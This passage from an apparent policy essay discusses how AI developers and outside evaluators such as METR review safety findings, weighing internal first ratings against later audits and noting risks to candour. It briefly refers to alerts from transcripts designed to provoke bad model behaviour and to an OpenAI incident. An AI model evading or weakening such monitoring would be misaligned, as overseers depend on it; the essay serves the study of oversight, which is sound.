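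There are also few qualified reviewers. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, has staff inside Anthropic, helped investigate OpenAI's incident and is assessing OpenAI's largest training run. If METR's staff share a mistaken assumption, that assumption could affect the reviews of both companies. Negotiators have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A ban would protect trade secrets but make the shortage worse.

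### The case for rating findings internally

Developers have good reasons to make the first rating themselves. Their staff know whether a strange transcript came from a broken test or from one designed to provoke bad behaviour. They can also respond at once, while an outsider might need days to understand an alert that requires a decision within half an hour. Somebody also has to be responsible for the outcome, and when Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, it said the safety of its models remained its own responsibility.

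Secrecy is another reason. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Developers can also cite cases where they chose the higher class themselves, as OpenAI did with Astra.

These are reasons for developers to rate findings first, but they don't rule out a later check. An auditor who re-rates a sample a month later doesn't delay the response to an alert, and the staff who made the original ratings can explain anything the auditor has misunderstood. Embedded evaluators already work on site with confidential material, so showing them a sample of old findings need not expose many more secrets.

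A stronger objection is that audits may make staff less candid. Engineers who expect outsiders to read every finding may record fewer of them or word them more cautiously, which would make the log less useful to everyone. A developer could reduce that risk by withholding the original raters' names from the auditor and publishing only how many findings the re-raters moved up and how many they moved down.
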